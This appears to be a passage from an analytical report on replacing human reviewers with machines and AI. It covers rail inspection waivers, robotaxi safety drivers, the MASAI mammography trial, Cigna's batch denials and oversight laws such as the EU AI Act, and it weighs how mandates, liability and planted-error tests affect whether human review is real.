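In April 2025 the railroads' trade association asked to cut visual track inspections from two a week to two a month, a 77% reduction. In December the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) let railroads cut them to one a week if a machine also measures the track every month. The permission lasts five years, and the regulator will consider further cuts after the first year.

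If the machine finds more than two geometry defects per 100 miles on a group of lines, or more than 0.1 of the most serious ones, the railroad has to go back to two visual inspections a week there until the track improves. The decision also forbids railroads from lowering the speed limit just before the machine passes, so that fewer faults count as defects, and then raising it again without repairing the track.

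The decision also creates some new review work. A qualified person must check the machine's data, and somebody must go to each defect and measure it. Railroads must act on the most serious defects at once and on all others within 24 hours, but these deadlines start only when the qualified person has confirmed the reading. The decision requires prompt confirmation but sets no time limit for it, so an understaffed data office could delay repairs.

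Union Pacific and BNSF began reducing inspections in spring 2026. CSX's plan, starting 1 July, covered about 3,000 route miles, according to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026). In the first month on BNSF's southern lines, people found 2,560 defects and machines found 157. The difference mostly reflects what each can detect, although the union presents it as a failure of the machines. The figures also show that inspectors still have many defects to find.

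In August, Norfolk Southern received permission to reduce visual inspections. Two trains have since derailed near Altoona, Pennsylvania, after two others earlier in the year. The Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that the company had not reduced visual inspections in that region, so the derailments are not evidence about the effect of fewer inspections.

The union has also turned to Congress. In May 2026 a House committee voted 35 to 31 for an amendment that would write twice-weekly visual inspections into law, BMWED (2026) reports. The amendment, published by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, would also forbid waivers for any method that fails to detect every recognised defect. Since the regulator found that no available technology can do that, the rule would prevent almost any substitution, even one that made track safer. *Capito throws cold water on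 adding rail safety language* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026) reports that a Senate committee chair was leaning against adding a rail safety measure to an extension of the existing transport law. Congress then extended that law until 11 December, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026).

The effect on jobs will be hard to monitor. The decision requires railroads to report every derailment on these lines and how far they have reduced visual inspections, but not how many inspectors they employ.

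### Safety drivers

A robotaxi company starts with safety drivers, a review role it intends to abolish. As long as every car has one, the company pays one person per car, just as an ordinary taxi firm does. An airline might also like to save money by cutting its second pilot, but the law forbids it.

Watching a car that rarely fails is difficult, for the same reasons people miss rare errors in other work. In 2017 Uber reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. In March 2018 one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had spent much of the trip looking at a phone, and that Uber had done too little to prevent such inattention. The second crew member had mainly recorded data, so keeping that person might not have saved Herzberg. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment,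 and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, opened rides without safety drivers to the public near Phoenix in 2020. It still uses remote workers. A car can request help from one of them, who answers a question or suggests a route but does not normally drive. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had one for every 15 to 20 cars in 2023.

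Replacing safety drivers with remote workers greatly reduces the labour cost of each ride. Suppose a safety driver earns $25 an hour and the car makes two rides an hour. The driver then adds $12.50 to the cost of each ride, while a remote worker on the same pay who covers 43 cars adds about 29 cents. The remote workers have not taken over all of the drivers' work, because nobody watches each car continuously any more. If a car's software does not detect a mistake, nothing triggers a request for help.

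Having so few people can also cause delays when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to staff to confirm. There were so many requests at the same time that staff answered late, and stationary cars blocked traffic.

Waymo's safety record without drivers is nevertheless very good. Its researchers reported in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles, the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places. This is a company study, though it uses crashes that Waymo has to report. It also compares Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers, not with Waymo's cars that have safety drivers, so it does not measure what a safety driver contributes.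 Safety drivers might still prevent some crashes, but employing one per car could make this extremely expensive.

Tesla has removed employees from its cars more recently and with less public evidence. It began its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 it started to offer some rides there with no employee on board, while its service in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a person at the wheel. By early 2026 Tesla had reported more than a dozen crashes in Austin to federal regulators but withheld its descriptions of them, so outsiders could not judge how many crashes the employees on board had prevented or failed to prevent. It also had not published the number of cars per remote worker.

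### Second readers of mammograms

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram because a single reader misses more cancers. Most women screened have no cancer, so nearly all second readings confirm the first. Radiologists are also scarce in many countries, so the second reading is an obvious place to save time.

The Swedish trial MASAI tested using AI in place of the second reader for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also helped the radiologists by marking suspicious areas in the riskier examinations.

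The main remaining question was about interval cancers, which doctors find between a clear screening result and the next screening. Some are new, but others are cancers the readers missed, so interval cancers are the closest thing here to escaped errors. In January 2026, the *Lancet* published the results from two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
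| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |

With the AI method, radiologists in the trial did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that standard. This is good evidence that the AI method did not make screening much worse, and weaker evidence that it prevented interval cancers.

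Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than double reading, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 might have appeared after the two years of follow-up, in which case finding them early could help. Some might never have caused harm, and treating those would be unnecessary. The trial's measure of sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, counts both kinds as successes, so the higher share with AI also needs careful interpretation.

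The time saved is useful but equal to few jobs. If a radiologist does 50 readings an hour, which is a rough assumption, 48,444 fewer readings save about 970 hours, or a little over half a year's work for one radiologist. Most second readers also examine women who have been called back and take tissue samples, so a hospital can use the time without laying anyone off.

Breast screening programmes have made different decisions about whether AI should replace a second reader. The region around Copenhagen began using AI to select mammograms for single reading in 2021. Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm went further in 2023 and replaced one of its two readers with AI, after a study there found that one radiologist with AI detected slightly more cancers than two radiologists. Britain kept two human readers and in February 2025 announced a trial with nearly 700,000 women to test whether one could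 be enough. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so hospitals there usually have no second reader to replace.

### How quickly failures show, and who pays

The four cases differ in how soon a missed fault becomes visible and how much of the harm falls on whoever decided to change the check.

| Case | When a missed fault shows | Who bears the loss | Who decides | Change in human checking |
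|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Months or years after the sale | Largely Ford, but also drivers | Ford | 350 veterans added |
| Track | When a train derails, if it does | Railroads, crews and people near the line | The regulator, at the railroads' request | Required visual inspections halved |
| Waymo | Usually at once | People in the crash, then Waymo | Waymo, with permits in some states | From one person per car to one per 43 cars |
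| MASAI | Within two years, or later | Mostly patients | Hospitals and screening programmes | 44% fewer readings |

Ford corrected itself because bad parts led to warranty claims and recalls, and no law required it to hire the veterans. Although so much of the loss fell on Ford, the correction took years, partly because a design fault can take years to appear. Boeing's losses came sooner after its faulty aircraft left the factory. It paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million in initial compensation, and the US aviation regulator limited its 737 production.

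A robotaxi company learns about a crash almost immediately, and one bad crash can ruin it. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. Within weeks, California accused Cruise of withholding information and suspended its permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The risk of such a crash gives companies a strong reason to keep safety drivers until the cars are safe without them. Because companies learn about crashes quickly, they also have the data to judge when that is, at least for common kinds of crash.

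Railroads will find it harder to learn from derailments alone. Suppose the lines with fewer inspections normally have 20 derailments a year because of track defects. If the true rate rose by 25%, the expected number would be 25, but even at the old rate, chance would produce 25 or more in about one year in six. The regulator could easily miss such an increase in its review after the first year, so it has to rely on defect counts. The limits it set cover only track geometry, which the machines measure best, so a rise in rotten ties or loose fastenings would not by itself force a railroad to restore inspections.

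In mammography, an individual hospital would learn even less from its own results. A patient whose cancer a reader missed usually can't tell whether a second reader would have seen it, so the hospital's financial losses would be a poor guide to the harm. To address this, Sweden ran a large trial that kept double reading for half of the women as a comparison group. US railroads are instead reducing inspections on whole groups of lines that they choose themselves, and comparing the track mainly with its own earlier condition. If defects rise after a harsh winter, or fall because the railroad has spent more on maintenance, nobody will be able to say with much confidence what the missing inspections would have changed.

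## Laws and liability that require a human reviewer

US railroads still have people inspect busy track at least once a week because a federal rule requires it, regardless of what the inspections are worth to the railroad. A firm with no such duty checks its work only when e × d × L > c, where e is the error rate, d is the share of errors a check catches, L is the firm's loss per escaped error and c is the cost of a check. A legal mandate requires the check even when this condition isn't met. Liability raises L, because a firm that has to compensate the people it harms must count their losses as well as its own. Insurance turns the expected loss into a premium, which may or may not reflect how well the firm checks.

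### The cheapest reviewer the law allows

In the report-writing example, the firm has dropped its human check, and an AI reviewer leaves an error in 1.6% of reports. Each error costs the firm $500 and other people $1,500. If a new law required a person to approve every report but did not say what share of errors that person must catch, the firm could choose how long the person spends reviewing.

| Time per report | Cost | Catch rate | Net gain to the firm | Net gain to everyone |
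|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | $8.00 | 70% | −$2.40 | +$14.40 |
| Five minutes | $4.00 | 40% | −$0.80 | +$8.80 |
| Five seconds | $0.07 | 0% | −$0.07 | −$0.07 |

Both options lose the firm money, so it chooses the cheaper one, a five-second signature on each report instead of a ten-minute check. For 36,000 reports a quarter, signing takes 50 hours and checking takes 6,000. The firm complies with the law, but as many errors reach the public as before.

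If the firm had to pay the full $2,000 for each escaped error, the ten-minute check would gain it $14.40 a report, and it would hire the reviewers without a mandate. The ten-minute check becomes its best choice once an error costs it more than about $833. But liability works only if victims notice the harm and claim. If one in 20 does, the firm pays an average of $75 per error towards the victim's $1,500 loss. This brings its total loss to $575, which is too little to justify even the five-minute check.

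Whether a reviewer's signature helps a firm defend itself also depends on the type of liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm must pay damages only if it failed to take reasonable care, and it may offer the signature as evidence that it did take care. Under strict liability, it must pay even if it took reasonable care, so a signature given without a real review is no defence.

An insurer could reward good review. If the firm were liable for the full $2,000, errors would cost an average of $32 a report without a human check and $9.60 with a ten-minute one. An insurer who could measure the share of errors that reviewers catch might cut the premium by up to $22.40 a report, far more than the check costs. But an insurer who asks only whether a person approves each report will give the same discount whether the reviewer spends ten minutes on it or five seconds.

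### What the main mandates require

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers and users of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias). When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

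The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. If organisations have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the authorities. But the article lets organisations arrange their own resources, and it sets no staffing level, time per case or share of errors that reviewers must catch. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that firms point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

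These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A firm that starts using a hiring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid the duties.

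Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists the exceptions: the person's explicit consent, a contract that makes the processing necessary, or a law that authorises it. A firm that relies on consent or a contract must let people ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

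The article sets no standard for the reviewer, although European regulators' guidance requires "meaningful" involvement. Since the restriction covers only decisions made solely by machine, a firm may try to avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

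The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) warned that human intervention could become a formality. In March, a draft from the Council, which represents EU governments, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the wider package in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) but still has to reach a deal with the European Parliament. Britain has already loosened its version of the rule, and a minister can now define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

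California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, is more specific about what a reviewer must do. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 1120* (2024), health insurers may not let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. The insurer must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of whoever is responsible for a denial.

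SB 1120 gives insurers up to five business days for most decisions made before or during treatment, and 72 hours for urgent ones. The regulator can fine insurers who take too long, but the law sets no minimum time for a review. The law requires a human reviewer for denials but lets software approve claims alone. Without this requirement, insurers would have less reason to pay for human review of denials than of approvals, because a wrong denial mainly hurts the patient, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

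### What people do with the power to overrule

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that all three approaches fail. Agencies can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding superficial review, and a right to request human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and have time to use it. Discretion does not guarantee good judgment. Police in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, and several studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly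 than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the seven documents that call for meaningful involvement defines it.

Green also cites some contrary evidence, a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The survey covers what policies require and does not compare error rates in places with and without them, so it is better evidence that these rules permit nominal review than of how often they lead to it.

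Green also argues, more worryingly, that an oversight rule can make a bad system easier to adopt. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give them. If judges are poor at spotting wrong scores, their discretion has helped justify the tool without correcting its mistakes.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

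The best-documented case of nominal review comes from the US health insurer Cigna. Many states required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx flagged claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

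At that speed, reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 75 doctors for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

But enforcing real review might not have created those jobs. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor examined the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims without checking them. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a test of the nervous system to PxDx would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing those claims would cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials would save. Cigna would then have reason to go back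 to paying the claims unchecked, which would benefit patients but create no reviewing jobs.

Cigna also stood to lose little from wrongly denying claims. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. A congressional letter described by ProPublica put the rate of overturned denials at about 80% in a different process, in which Cigna decides before treatment. Even if 80% of PxDx appeals succeeded, Cigna would pay only 4% of the claims it had denied.

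Cigna (2023) called the reporting inaccurate. In its fuller reply, Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims it examines automatically, and uses simple code matching with no AI. The company says that its medical directors review claims where the codes do not match. It also says that it denies nobody care, because patients have already had the treatment, that most patients owe nothing extra, and that savings go to its clients.

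Most of this reply is compatible with the 1.2-second figure, because a system can pay most claims and still give the rest no real review. Cigna and Muney disagree about whether doctors reviewed the denials. Muney said that no doctor or nurse did. A doctor's signature adds nothing if the codes contain everything that matters, but one case that ProPublica followed suggests that they don't always. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency, then rejected a first appeal because the patient had no earlier record of the deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and found the test justified.

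Muney said his team had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, another large insurer. UnitedHealthcare told ProPublica that its technology makes fast decisions that comply with the law, but did not directly say whether it had such a system. Patients have sued Cigna in California. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports that the company says the suits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead.

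SB 1120 applies to any software tool, whether or not it uses AI, and to reviews both before and after treatment. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds could hardly claim to have considered 50 medical histories. But to detect this, the regulator has to look at how long reviews take, and in Cigna's case journalists revealed those figures.

### Who takes the blame

A firm may want to keep a reviewer who catches nothing, in part to shield itself from blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The fatal Uber crash in Arizona fits this pattern, since prosecutors charged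 the safety driver but not the company.

The value-of-a-check rule leaves out the benefit of having a named reviewer to blame. If that spares the firm a quarter of the $500 it loses when an error gets through, the reviewer's five-second signature is worth $2 a report, even though it catches no errors. The signature costs seven cents, so the firm would keep the role even if no law required it.

A firm can shift only some of the blame onto a reviewer. Employers usually have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, so a reviewer is more likely to face criminal charges, dismissal or public anger than to pay damages. The risk of blame may also make reviewers more careful, provided they have the time and information to act on their doubts. SB 1120's requirement to name the person responsible gives the treating doctor someone to argue with, but it may also put a reviewer's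 name on a decision that software effectively made.

### The second pilot

Large airliners must have two pilots, and this rule has preserved a job that still involves real work. Autopilot flies modern aircraft for most of a journey, so airlines could save money by carrying fewer pilots. On long flights they often carry three or four, who take turns to rest while two stay at the controls. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, and some flights could then carry two pilots instead of three. A more ambitious proposal would have only one pilot on board.

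Airlines and manufacturers argue that single-pilot flying would cut costs and help when pilots are scarce, and that better automation could make up for the missing pilot. Airbus has tested a system called Dragonfly, which can divert and land an aircraft if the crew cannot. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started studying single-pilot flying in 2021, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025).

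According to African Pilot, the study, by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, concluded in June 2025 that nobody could currently show that flying with one pilot at the controls during the cruise was as safe as flying with two. A lone pilot might fall ill, grow tired or doze off, and would have nobody to cross-check their actions. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that current cockpit technology could not adequately reduce these risks. EASA wants more research and "smart cockpits" that automate more functions and monitor the pilot, according to Flying's *EASA Pauses Single-Pilot Research*. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois says projects such as Dragonfly may stay at the research stage for some years.

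The study found a lack of evidence that reduced crews are as safe, not evidence that they are more dangerous. It also started from current cockpits, which manufacturers designed for two people. Pilots' unions, which have jobs as well as passengers to protect, campaigned hard against the change. But under EASA's approach, whoever wants to remove the second pilot has to prove that doing so is safe, while the AI Act requires no such proof from a firm that cuts its reviewers' time from ten minutes to one.

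The burden of proof matters here because an airline could remove its second pilots, see no difference for years and wrongly conclude that they had never been needed. For a rough calculation, suppose a second pilot costs $150 an hour, a flight lasts two hours and a crash does $1 billion of harm. The second pilot is worth the $300 if they prevent one crash in every 3.3 million flights. At that rate, second pilots at an airline with 1,000 flights a day would prevent one crash about every nine years, on average.

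An airline would also find it hard to make the second pilot a reviewer in name only. The rule requires them to be on the aircraft for the whole flight. Both pilots take turns flying and monitoring, which keeps them in practice, and regular simulator sessions test how they respond to sudden failures. A second pilot also has a strong personal interest in catching the other's mistakes. The job is quite different from a dedicated review role, because checking is only part of it.

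### Making the review real

Lawmakers who want more than a signature have several options, each of which changes a different part of the firm's calculation.

| Remedy | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time per case | The firm cannot save money by rushing | Reviewers wait without reading |
| Power to stop work | A reviewer's objection has an effect | Managers discourage objections |
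| Tests with planted errors | The regulator can measure the catch rate | Reviewers recognise the tests |
| Published error rates | Customers can punish bad review | Firms count only the easy errors |
| Strict liability | The firm pays for other people's losses | Victims never find out or never claim |

Planting errors is the best-supported way to test whether reviewers catch them. In 2015, undercover US government testers got fake weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Counting the screeners or their hours would not have revealed this failure. Planted errors may also improve reviewers' performance. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images of bags for weapons that rarely appeared. Short bursts of practice with frequent weapons and immediate feedback led them to miss fewer of the rare ones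 afterwards.

Minimum review times are easy to enforce where reviewers work on a computer, because the system can record how long each file stays open. Even a one-minute minimum would have ruled out Cigna's batches. But there seems to be no good test of whether such a minimum reduces errors, and a minimum long enough for a difficult case wastes time on an easy one.

Reviewers need the power to stop work in order to correct it, but Green's evidence suggests that this power is not enough, because officials in courts and police forces already had it and often used it badly. Green would instead require agencies to show that the planned human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then to submit that evidence to public review. EASA takes a similar approach to the second pilot, but nobody has tested it on a large scale for algorithms.

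Evidence on the effects of publishing error rates comes mainly from other fields and is disputed. A well-known study found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades, but a later reanalysis found no clear effect. Restaurant customers can at least see the grade and eat elsewhere, while patients usually can't leave an insurer their employer chose.

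The closest evidence on strict liability is that firms under earnings pressure have lower injury rates in states with high workers' compensation premiums. That insurance market works partly because injured workers know they have been injured. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. The new rules cover injury, property damage and loss of personal data files, but not being wrongly denied a job or loan. Hiring and lending decisions are among those for which the AI Act requires human oversight.

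Requiring firms to catch a minimum share of errors would protect the public more directly than requiring them to employ a person, but it might not protect the reviewer's job. In the report-writing example, two AI reviewers whose misses overlap as much as those in Kohli's test catch about 75% of errors for roughly $1 a report. An AI reviewer followed by a person catches 88% for $8.50, if their misses are independent. If the regulator required 70%, the firm would use the two AI reviewers. At 85%, the firm would keep the person, at least until it found a cheaper combination of AI reviewers that met the standard.
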